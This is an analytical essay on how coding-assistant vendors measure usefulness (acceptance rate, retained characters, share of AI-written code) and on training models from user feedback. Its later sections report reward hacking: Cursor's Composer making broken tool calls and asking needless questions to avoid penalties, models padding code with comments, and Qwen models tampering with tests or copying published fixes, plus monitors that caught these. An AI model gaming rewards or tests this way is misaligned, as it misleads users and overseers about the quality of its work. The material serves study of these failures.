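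The share of suggestions that the developer had recently accepted was the model's second most important input, after the editor version. Removing this share lowered the model's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. Accepted and rejected suggestions didn't differ meaningfully in how similar they were to the code before them.

These results don't prove that developers accept code out of habit. Some people write repetitive code that is easy to predict, so the tool may be consistently more useful to them. Jiang and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which satisfied developers come to trust the tool and use it more. The logs aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The data also come from 12 projects at a single company, and the model may have learned the habits of the same people it was later tested on.

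Whichever explanation is right, a difference in acceptance rate between two teams that use the same product may come mostly from the developers and their work.

### Developers who felt faster

The main evidence for acceptance rate as a measure of productivity is that it correlates with how productive developers feel. A randomised trial in 2025 cast doubt on whether that feeling is accurate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced open-source developers work on tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026).

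The developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. Simon Willison, a programmer who wrote about the trial, points out that 56% of them had never used Cursor, the trial's main tool. Some of the slowdown may therefore have come from learning a new editor.

The trial doesn't refute the 2022 survey. If all developers overestimated their speed by the same 40 percentage points, those who felt most productive would still be the most productive, and GitHub's interpretation of the correlation with acceptance rate would hold. Sixteen developers are too few to show whether the overestimates are that uniform. But the trial does show that a whole group of experts can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up at all. Acceptance rate's main support is a weak correlation with such judgements, so it needs a better test.

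METR began a second experiment in August 2025, using newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports quite different results.

| Developers | Work done | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
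| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates is statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part for the same reason, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. If developers leave out the tasks on which AI would save the most time, the average saving looks smaller than it is. Some participants also worked on other things while an agent was running, so their recorded times were hard to interpret. METR concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates.

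Developers' own estimates are now far higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR distrusts the size of these answers, partly because of what happened in its first trial. Its own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated.

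The latest result comes from a pilot in which everyone worked on the same task, making a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the speedup doesn't measure the total benefit of using AI.

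The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a description of AI tools. METR believes that developers were already getting more of a speedup by early 2026, and the models have improved a great deal since then, but METR has no reliable figure for the gain. Nobody has shown that the gap between developers' perceived and measured speed has closed, so anyone who validates an acceptance rate against a survey today has the same problem as in 2022.

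A tool can also save a developer time while making more work for colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but the amount of software the firms produced did not rise as much. With agents, the cause was a bottleneck in code review, where other developers check changes. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. An acceptance rate can't reflect this extra work, because the developer accepts the code before anyone reviews it.

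### What newer models change

Several of these studies tested models that are now obsolete. The version of Lightspeed's model that Sahoo and colleagues studied had only 350 million parameters, and few developers would now choose CodeLlama or GPT-3.5. The acceptance rates and time savings measured with these models are a poor guide to current products. Developers might delete fewer of a newer model's suggestions, and the model would probably save them more than a minute on a six-minute task.

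Acceptance is still an ambiguous signal when the model is better. Clover ran on Google's Gemini 3, which is far more capable than the models in the older studies, and students still edited about half the lines they accepted. Developers can still accept a suggestion just to read it, or learn from one and reject it. With any model, acceptance can also be a poor guide to time saved, because developers can reject many bad suggestions in seconds, while one good suggestion may save them several minutes.

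Better models may make acceptance rates more informative in one respect, because more of the accepted code will be correct. But better models also give developers less reason to check each suggestion. A developer who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions in a row may well accept the next one without reading it, so the rate would stay high even when a suggestion was wrong.

### A cheap alarm

The best argument for acceptance rate is that it can reveal serious failures quickly. Suppose a faulty update lowers the rate from 30% to 20%. An A/B test would need about 290 suggestions in each group to detect the drop, using the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection. By the same standards, detecting a 10% change in task time would take about 290 people in each group, if each contributed one measurement. That estimate uses figures from the RealHumanEval study, where tasks took 358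 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 153 seconds.

The first calculation is too optimistic because it treats suggestions as independent, even though acceptance rates vary widely between developers. A real test would need at least a few dozen developers. A vendor with thousands of users could run it in a day without asking them to do anything.

Jiang and colleagues' study may contain a real example. Developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions of the editor, which the company told the researchers generally came with newer AI models. The company attributed the drop to outdated training data, saying that programming libraries had changed and the model's suggestions had become less relevant. If so, the lower acceptance rate reflected a real decline in quality. However, the study didn't assign versions at random, and the developers who updated first may also have been harder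 to please.

A sudden fall in the acceptance rate within one product is a good reason to investigate, provided the users, the display rules and the definition of the rate haven't changed. A low rate by itself is weaker evidence of failure, as the larger CodeLlama's 5% shows. A fall can reveal only failures that developers notice before they press Tab, such as suggestions in the wrong language. Suggestions accepted by mistake raise the rate, as when a student in the Clover study accepted "count--".

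## What happens when models are trained on usage signals

A vendor that uses its acceptance rate to detect problems still needs people to look at the number and decide what to change. Some vendors have automated that step by training the model on acceptances and rejections, so that developers accept more of its suggestions. This can make the model more helpful, or it can raise the acceptance rate without making the model any more helpful.

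### From a threshold to a reward

With a display filter, an engineer picks a threshold, and the language model that writes the suggestions stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the engineer picks a reward, a number for each possible outcome, and a training algorithm changes the model to increase its average reward.

Cursor trains its suggestion model, Tab, in this way, using what Jackson and colleagues call policy gradient methods. The model's output is partly random, so in similar situations it will sometimes make one suggestion, sometimes another and sometimes none. The system records how the developer responded and makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely in future. In its simplest form, the rule is

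change in the model's weights ∝ reward × gradient of log(probability of the output)

The gradient for an output is the direction in which to move the weights to make that output more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. An output with a reward of zero has no direct effect, but it can still become more common. Probabilities have to add up to one, so if training makes rejected suggestions less likely, it makes everything else more likely, including showing nothing.

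The rule works properly only with outputs from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to give the new version to users and collect fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so there is plenty of data. Drifting towards easy suggestions might take a product team months of A/B tests, but it could happen much sooner in a training loop that updates a dozen times a day.

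### Cursor's 25% example

Jackson and colleagues explain their reward with a simplified example, in which they want Tab to make a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

expected reward for showing = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 25%. Below that, the model does better by showing nothing. A model trained on this reward should learn when not to show a suggestion, so nobody has to build a separate filter or estimate p explicitly.

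The same reasoning works for any pair of numbers. If an acceptance earns a and a rejection costs b, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward when

p > b / (a + b)

So a vendor that chooses a reward also chooses a display threshold. The threshold is right for the developer only if it equals the break-even probability, above which a suggestion saves time on average. One way to make them equal is to use the time saved or lost as the reward. In the earlier example, the reward would be 12 seconds minus the checking time for an accepted suggestion, and a penalty equal to the checking time for a rejected one.

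| Time to check a suggestion | Reward for an acceptance | Penalty for a rejection | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 11 | 1 | 8% |
| 3 seconds | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| 6 seconds | 6 | 6 | 50% |

Cursor's numbers, 0.75 and 0.25, have the same three-to-one ratio as the middle row. They would suit the developer in that row but make the tool too quiet for the first developer and too intrusive for the third. Cursor offers them only as an illustration and doesn't publish its real threshold, but any single reward for all users has this problem.

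The simple reward has a second flaw, which is that it can favour short suggestions too heavily. In the line-by-line model, a one-line suggestion had an 80% chance of acceptance and a five-line suggestion had a 33% chance. Their expected rewards are 0.55 and 0.08, so training would favour the single line, even though the longer suggestion contributes twice as much accepted code on average. Cursor deployed a more complicated reward that accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the possibility that Tab will jump elsewhere in the code and make further suggestions. Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula.

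Rewarding accepted suggestions by the line can correct the bias towards short suggestions. If an acceptance adds 0.75 per line to the reward and a rejection still subtracts 0.25 in total, the best length in the line-by-line model is four lines, with an expected reward of 1.08. However, this reward also increases if the model adds lines that do nothing.

### Twenty-one per cent fewer suggestions

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher accept rate. Multiplying the two changes gives the change in the number of acceptances:

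0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01

Developers therefore accepted about 1% more suggestions than before, and the main change was that they rejected fewer. Cursor doesn't give the original acceptance rate, but if it was 25%, then for every 100 suggestions the old model made, developers accepted 25 and rejected 75. The new model would make 79, of which developers would accept 25 and reject 54. That 28% drop in rejections is a real improvement as long as the accepted suggestions didn't get shorter, but Cursor doesn't report their length. If their average length fell by more than about 1%, Tab contributed less code than before.

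Showing fewer suggestions can't explain the whole result. Even a perfect filter, which hid 21% of suggestions and only ones developers would have rejected, could raise the rate by only 27% (1 / 0.79). No real filter comes close to that, so either the training also changed the suggestions themselves or developers changed their behaviour. The new suggestions could have been more accurate or just easier to accept, and the two published percentages are consistent with both.

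Inception reports an even larger change for Mercury Edit 2, its model for next edit suggestions. Zuo's *Mercury Edit 2* gives the company's figures as a 48% higher accept rate with 27% fewer edits shown, which works out to 8% more acceptances. Kilo, a coding tool that offers the model, attributes the higher acceptance to training on human feedback with KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each output. Again, the gain is more than a filter alone could produce, but acceptances don't measure how much code developers got.

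An open-source project has tried to reproduce Cursor's method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an editor plugin that reports an acceptance when the developer presses Tab, and a rejection when the developer makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The same counting problem now affects what the model learns. If a developer spent twelve seconds reading a long suggestion, the plugin would apparently report a rejection, so the model would learn to avoid suggestions that take time to read.

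RLinf didn't have enough users to test this, so it used another language model to score completions from 0 to 10. Training raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to 6.9. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 6.5. The smaller model's result is suspiciously good. RLinf seems to have used the same judge for training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly. A vendor that trains on acceptances and then uses acceptance rate to decide whether to release the model has the same problem.

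More vendors now have the data to do this. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub began training on interaction data from individual Copilot plans on 24 April 2026, unless users opted out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, justified the change by saying that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates. Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* tells users of its code editor that every prediction they accept or dismiss "helps shape what comes next".

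### Padding with comments

GitHub had earlier blamed its focus on acceptance rate for too many short suggestions. In 2025, it used reinforcement learning to train a new completion model, with rewards and penalties for quality, relevance and helpfulness. GitHub reports that an early version had the opposite problem. It over-optimised for longer completions and added too many comments (notes in the code that the computer ignores). GitHub calls this reward hacking.

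GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused the problem, or whether the reward included user behaviour. But comments are an obvious way to make a completion longer. They can't stop a program from compiling or make it fail a test, and they can make code look more helpful. The size-based reward described above can create a strong incentive to add them. Four lines of real code have an expected reward of 1.08. One line of real code followed by three lines of comments has an expected reward of 2.35, if developers accept it as readily as they would the one line alone.

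GitHub's remedy was to add "comment guardrails", which penalise unnecessary commentary and keep completions concise. A model could still add other filler, such as needless variables or checks for errors that can't happen, and a crude penalty could discourage comments that would help a colleague.

Other researchers have found similar padding in models that weren't trained on user behaviour. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) warns that extra lines of code can earn "spurious rewards", and adds a separate reward to control the number of lines. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team describe models that learned to write increasingly verbose web-page code because an AI judge, which saw only the code and some screenshots, scored it higher. When the researchers replaced the judge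 with a system that clicked through the finished page in a browser, the code's length stayed stable.

When a programmer types "def" to start defining a function in a Python file, the file won't run until the definition is finished. Cognition describes a Windsurf completion model that responds to "def" by proposing an edit to make the file runnable again. Code models generally learn that code should run, which is reasonable for finished code but not for a line someone is still typing. Cognition says this hack is easy to fix, but that there are a thousand more like it.

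### Learning from what developers do next

Vendors can also train on developer behaviour other than pressing Tab. This avoids some of the ambiguity of acceptances, for which the model receives the same reward whether the developer keeps the code or deletes it a moment later.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a completion model on the code that developers at Tencent Cloud ended up with. When the tool receives a request, it records the text just before and just after the cursor. It then tracks what appears between those two pieces of text until the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text. It treats whatever is there at that point as the correct completion, whether the developer accepted a suggestion, corrected it, or ignored it and typed something else.

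The code in the gap is often much longer than a useful suggestion, so a second language model cuts it down to a single logical unit that a developer can check within seconds. Training on these examples raised the acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%. The model learns to reproduce the code in these examples, so it can't do well by staying silent or by attracting careless Tab presses. But part of the gain could come from shorter suggestions, which developers accept more readily. The model will also learn any mistakes in the final code that developers accepted without noticing.

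Microsoft used cursor movements to train a model that predicts where in a file a developer will next want to edit. Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026), in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, report that employees who tried the first version found that it suggested jumps too often. The training data contained too few examples in which the right prediction was no jump. After the team added more of these, an A/B test showed a 23% increase in code written through next edit suggestions, but developers rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones.

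The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The reward was higher the closer the predicted location was to where the developer's cursor actually went, and lower for unnecessary jumps. The new version increased the amount of code written through the feature and reduced rejections. Together, these two improvements are better evidence than a higher acceptance rate alone.

This reward is hard to earn with trivial suggestions, because the model has to predict something the developer does anyway. But it also penalizes useful suggestions for things the developer didn't do. If a developer changes a function and forgets to update one of the places that use it, the model would lose reward for suggesting that place, because the developer in the training data never went there.

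### Composer's training signals

When an agent carries out a whole task, the developer often doesn't accept or reject the work at any single moment, so the vendor has to infer its quality from what the developer does later.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its agent model, Composer, on real users' responses. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests, including tasks taken from its own engineers' work, and releases the new version if the results show no significant decline. Each cycle takes about five hours.

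The post names only some of the signals. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Cursor's Heule and Katz, explains two that the company uses to compare versions of the software around its models. The "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's changes that are still in the code after fixed periods. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message. If the user moves on to another feature, the agent probably succeeded, and if the user pastes in an error report, it probably didn't.

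Cursor reports the results of A/B testing for Composer 1.5 in 2026:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Users sending a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but the first two are small. If these are relative changes and 10% of users' replies had expressed dissatisfaction before, the new figure would be 9.7%. With Cursor's volume of traffic, such small effects could well be statistically significant, but readers can't check because Cursor doesn't give the number of users or any confidence intervals.

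The first two measures are also close to what Cursor trained the model to improve, so they aren't an independent test of whether it became more useful. The share of edits that persist has the same weakness as acceptance rate, since an agent can raise it by attempting only safe edits. Composer did learn to avoid risky ones.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Agents act by calling tools, for example to open a file or run a command, and a call in the wrong format fails. When training its Composer model, Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer could never receive a negative reward for such an example. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

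The training rule can produce this behaviour without the model planning it, although Cursor describes it as deliberate. When Composer properly attempted a hard task and failed, the negative reward made that attempt less likely. When it made a broken call, Cursor discarded the example, so the call wasn't penalised. Over many updates, genuine failed attempts became less likely and broken calls more likely. The same process makes Tab more likely to show no suggestion, which Cursor intended. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by keeping the examples with broken calls and giving them a negative reward. It doesn't say how it discovered the problem.

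The second fault was harder to see. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But because of what the company calls a quirk in the reward, making the risky edit never became the better choice. Without a fix, the share of responses that contained edits would have fallen steeply.

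The threshold formula shows how that can happen. If a good edit adds *a* to the reward, a bad edit subtracts *b* and a question adds nothing, the agent should edit when its chance of success is above *b* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, the threshold is 50%. As *a* shrinks towards zero, the threshold rises towards 100%, and the agent does best by asking a question every time. Cursor hasn't published its reward, so its quirk may have been different, but it had the same effect. Staff noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

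Both faults arise in the same way as an inflated acceptance rate. Cursor left certain outcomes out of the calculation, and the model shifted towards those outcomes. A vendor that stops making mid-line suggestions also raises its acceptance rate by leaving out hard cases, but there a person makes the decision rather than the model.

### Would users notice?

Cursor accepts that training on live users creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because a model can exploit any flaw in the system that collects and interprets the data. But it argues that hacks are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and object when it doesn't happen. Cursor also says that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and that each attempted hack reveals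 a flaw to fix.

Reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want, so an argument that assumes the reward does capture it leaves out the problem. A user's objection can correct the model only if the user notices the fault and reacts in a way the system records, and the system counts that reaction against the right behaviour. The known faults differ a lot in how far they meet these conditions.

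| Learned behaviour | Would users notice? | Would their reaction correct the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a tool call on a hard task | Probably, because the task stalls | Not while the vendor discards the example |
| Asking an unnecessary question | Sometimes, though one question looks reasonable | Only if the reward counts it as a cost |
| Padding code with comments | Usually | Yes, if they reject or delete the padding |
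| Staying silent when a suggestion would help | Rarely | No, because there is nothing to reject |
| Writing plausible code with a hidden bug | Often only much later | Only if the system is still tracking the code |

The first two are the faults Cursor reported, and neither illustrates its argument well. Users may well have complained about the broken calls, but Cursor was discarding those conversations. It found the excess questions by monitoring the overall edit rate, which individual users can't see.

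Most users also don't say much about an agent's work. Wang and colleagues had a language model label 535,737 exchanges between senior engineers at their company and a coding assistant. Excluding the first message of each task, 76.6% of the engineers' replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. The researchers had told the labelling model to choose neutral when in doubt, which probably raised the neutral share. Negative replies outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one. A model trained on such feedback learns much more about avoiding complaints than about being useful, and it can avoid complaints by attempting less.

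Of the complaints, 56.6% were about mistakes in carrying out the task and 21.1% were about misunderstood requests. Users can see these faults, but they seldom complain in their next message about working code that will be hard to maintain.

Some evidence also supports Cursor's side. Cognition trained its agent model SWE-1.6 on a large set of simulated tasks, and an early version scored 11% higher than its predecessor on a standard benchmark. But *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had also picked up habits that annoyed people. It checked its work excessively, and it searched code by running terminal commands instead of using the tools provided. The commands helped it finish faster, but users had to approve one every 10 to 20 seconds. The benchmark didn't measure this, but Cognition's staff noticed it when they used the model.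 Training on real users could have penalised the habit if their annoyance showed up in something Cognition recorded.

A model may also behave differently in a simulation than in real use. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes detect a fake environment and then try tricks to get a better reward. Training on live traffic removes this difference because the model learns in the environment where people use it.

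Wang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that user feedback can teach a model something useful, because they tested their model on tasks that didn't involve user reactions. They labelled each part of a conversation as good, bad or neutral according to the user's next reply, then used a version of KTO to train a model to favour the good parts and avoid the bad ones. The model solved 59.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on the same conversations without the labels. On an internal benchmark, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%.

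The results depended heavily on how they used the feedback. In a simpler method, they kept the ordinary training procedure but gave less weight to the parts that users had disliked. Reducing the weight by 20% raised the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 44.4%. Removing those parts lowered it to 37.2%, apparently because even a response that a user disliked contains a lot of good code. A vendor that threw away everything users rejected could end up with a worse model.

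Wang and colleagues also decided against training a separate model to predict user satisfaction and using its predictions as a reward. Such a model can easily score any number of outputs, but it is a fixed and simplified version of what users want, and they expected a stronger coding model to exploit the difference. They used a fixed set of past conversations instead. This prevents the model's behaviour from changing the data it learns from, but the feedback goes out of date as the model improves.

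Cursor's comparison with simulated training also leaves out monitoring. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but the vendor can inspect how it earned that score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled a library to reconstruct its interface. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring tools. Users might not have objected to either, since a developer who has lost code may be glad if an agent recovers it from a cache.

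The Qwen team had similar success with monitoring. Its models sometimes passed tests by looking up the published fix or tampering with the tests. After the team added a check on task quality and a monitor that reviewed each step the model took, the share of benchmark tasks solved by these shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

Cursor also monitors its simulated training for unwanted habits. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another point stopped using any tool except the terminal. The company adds new rewards when it sees such behaviour. Users would quickly notice pages of reasoning in their code, but they might not care which tool the agent used if the result was good.

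Composer currently gets a response from the user within about an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks and work for several hours between responses. It thinks the feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a complete result. That is plausible for a web page that either works or doesn't, but when a change spans hundreds of files, a user who has not read the code can judge only the parts that are easy to see.

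## Replacement metrics and how each can be gamed

Most proposed replacements for acceptance rate measure how much code a tool contributes. A vendor can't usually raise such a measure by hiding suggestions or cutting them short, but can raise it by making the tool write more code than the job needs, which the developer then has to read and maintain.

### Characters per opportunity

Codeium proposed characters per opportunity as the definitive way to compare completion tools. Its post, now on Cognition's website, breaks the metric into five factors:

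characters per opportunity = attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token

The attempt rate is the share of opportunities at which the tool tries to produce a suggestion, and the feedback rate is the share of those attempts that reach the screen. Their product is the shown rate. Separating them distinguishes a tool that rarely tries from one that is too slow or filters its output. The product of the last two factors is the average length of an accepted suggestion.

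Codeium reported an overall figure of 1.27 and cited a larger model as an example of why the metric was needed. The model, which had 60% more weights than its predecessor, raised the acceptance rate by several percentage points in an A/B test. But it was slower on the same hardware, and developers had often moved on before a suggestion appeared. The feedback rate fell so far that characters per opportunity went down, a decline that a team watching only acceptance rate might have missed, releasing the slow version. If the acceptance rate had risen from 30% to 33%, for example, a 10% fall in the feedback rate would have cancelled the gain. Codeium had to compress the model to make it fast enough.

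Codeium also claims that nobody can game the metric, which is only partly true. The metric does resist the tricks Codeium accused its rivals of using. Hiding useful suggestions lowers it, and so does replacing a five-line suggestion with its first line. A tool that skips mid-line positions scores zero there.

A metric that counts accepted characters can be inflated with verbose code. If a tool can write the same function in 60 or 120 characters, and developers accept both versions equally often, the longer version scores twice as high.

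The metric also doesn't account for interruptions, because a rejected suggestion leaves it unchanged. A vendor can therefore maximise it by showing every suggestion that has any chance of acceptance. The table uses the earlier example of 100 opportunities, in which a suggestion takes three seconds to check and an acceptance saves 12 seconds of writing. It assumes that every accepted suggestion has 50 characters.

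| Display policy | Acceptance rate | Characters per opportunity | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 33% | 16.5 | 96 s |
| Hide below 25% | 56% | 14.0 | 186 s |
| Hide below 60% | 80% | 8.0 | 132 s |

A vendor that maximised characters per opportunity would choose the policy that saves the least time. One that maximised acceptance rate would choose the 60% threshold, and neither would choose the best policy.

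Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because companies define an opportunity differently. Codeium counted every action in the editor, while GitHub counted only moments when its rules allowed a suggestion. Copilot's 1.98 characters per opportunity, calculated from its 2022 averages, therefore can't be compared directly with Codeium's 1.27.

Codeium would accept a small loss on this metric in return for a large gain in acceptance rate. It argues that developers "feel" acceptance, since each press of Tab is a small reward, and that they judge the tool by that feeling. It adds that vendors can't take this too far, because each further gain in acceptance rate loses more output. This position is surprising, since Codeium accused its rivals of sacrificing output for acceptance, and its own *The Art of Analytics* says that acceptance rate doesn't correlate with real productivity in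 any way. A better reason for the trade is that it can save developers time by reducing useless interruptions. In the table, moving from the first policy to the second loses 15% of the characters but nearly doubles the time saved.

### Ratio of completed code

JetBrains prefers a metric that doesn't depend on counting opportunities:

ratio of completed code = characters inserted by completion / all characters written

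This ratio shows the downside of hiding suggestions: it fell in all four of JetBrains' filter tests while the acceptance rate rose. However, de Moor and colleagues could estimate only its numerator from old logs, so measuring the full effect of a change requires an A/B test.

Padding is again the easiest way to inflate the ratio. Suppose the tool supplies 400 of the 1,000 characters in a file, or 40%. If it uses 600 characters for the same work, the ratio rises to 50% (600 / 1,200). The developer still types 600 characters by hand and has 200 more to read.

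The ratio can also include code that the developer deleted. A developer might accept a 60-character suggestion to read it properly, then delete it and type 60 different characters. Completion would account for half of the characters written, although none of its code remained.

### Retained characters

Counting only the code that developers keep fixes this problem:

retained characters = accepted characters still in the file after a chosen time

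The stricter acceptance rate for Ansible Lightspeed applied the same idea to whole suggestions. Counting characters also gives more credit for longer suggestions and partial credit for suggestions that developers edit.

In 2025, GitHub announced a 20% increase in accepted and retained characters, but it didn't state how long code had to remain to count as retained. The increase doesn't show that more of each suggestion stayed in the developer's final code, as GitHub said it did, because developers had also accepted a larger share of suggestions. A check after a few minutes also can't establish what will be in the final code.

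The choice of time window can change the result a lot. With GitHub's 2022 counts of unchanged suggestions, switching from a ten-minute window to a 30-second one would have raised the metric by 37% without any change to the product.

After 30 seconds, the developer may not have run the code, and after a month, someone may have replaced good code because the project's requirements changed. De Moor and colleagues ask what time frame would be right for measuring productivity, but don't settle on one. They suspect that short windows favour features that developers enjoy, and doubt customers will pay for a tool that only makes developers feel faster.

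To inflate this metric, a tool has to add text that nobody bothers to delete. Comments work well for this, and GitHub had to penalise unnecessary ones when it trained its model. Needless error checks may survive even longer, because a developer can't safely remove them without understanding them first.

### Explicit cancel rate

None of the metrics so far counts the annoyance of an unwanted suggestion. The explicit cancel rate tries to:

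explicit cancel rate = suggestions actively dismissed / suggestions shown

De Moor and colleagues reason that actively dismissing a suggestion is more likely to indicate frustration than continuing to type. That seems sensible, although developers also move the cursor for reasons unrelated to the suggestion.

A vendor can lower the cancellation rate by showing more suggestions that developers don't cancel. Suppose a tool shows 200 suggestions and developers cancel 20, a rate of 10%. The vendor then adds 200 short suggestions that appear briefly while developers are typing, and they cancel four of those. The rate falls to 6% (24 / 400), even though the tool interrupts developers twice as many times and they cancel more suggestions. Dividing cancellations by hours of work instead would reveal the increase.

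Hiding suggestions can also lower the cancel rate, and a tool that showed almost none would rarely annoy users. The rate is therefore most useful alongside a measure of output, such as the ratio of completed code.

### Share of code written by AI

Codeium gave its customers a broader metric:

percentage of code written = new code from AI / all new code

Codeium reported 44.6% across more than 700,000 individual users. It counts only code that developers accept and leave unmodified until they commit it (save it to the project's history). If a developer accepts five lines and changes three, Codeium counts two. The figure excludes code from chat and doesn't track what happens to the code in later commits.

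One of Codeium's two posts attributes each character to the AI or the developer, while the example in the other counts whole lines. If a developer corrects one letter in a 40-character line, the AI keeps nearly all the credit under the first method and gets none under the second. Both posts report the same figure of 44.6%.

Codeium also calls this metric impossible to game, but says it doesn't measure productivity, partly because accepted code is often boilerplate, or routine code that takes little thought. It recommends that customers also look at the time taken by pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone usually reviews before merging them into the project. It says each 25 percentage points of AI-written code has been associated with a 10% reduction in pull request time, but it doesn't publish the data. The companies that used the tool most may have differed in other ways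 that affected this time.

The measured share of code written by AI depends heavily on which code is counted, as the dispute over Anthropic's figure shows. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* instead estimated, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, that AI was writing about 50% of the lines merged into shared code. The figure could approach 90% if it included all useful code, such as single-use scripts.

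Counting one-off scripts can easily produce such a large difference. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines, half of them from AI. If AI also writes 4,000 lines of scripts that are never merged, its share of the total is 90% (4,500 / 5,000), though its share of merged code is still 50%. That October, Michigan Public (2025) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, had declined to give a percentage because the company was still working out how to measure it precisely.

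Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has since provided a measured figure, reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. A footnote explains that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, which confirms that much of the disagreement was about what to count. The footnote also calls the 80% figure conservative, because some of Claude's lines go unattributed and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. TechSpot reported that an Anthropic executive was still quoting more than 90% that spring.

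Other companies' figures have risen too. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimated the share there at about 80%, but also said it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing.

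Surveys of other organisations give lower figures. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) describes a DX survey of developers at more than 500 organisations. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a Sonar survey in which developers and their managers put the average share for 2025 at 42%, including code that AI had only "significantly assisted". These figures are estimates from memory, and EconoTimes points out that their definitions differ too much for them to be averaged.

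Verbose code also raises the share of lines written by AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, re-examined data from METR's first trial and found that developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). At that ratio, an AI that did half the work would write 65% of the lines (1.83 / 2.83).

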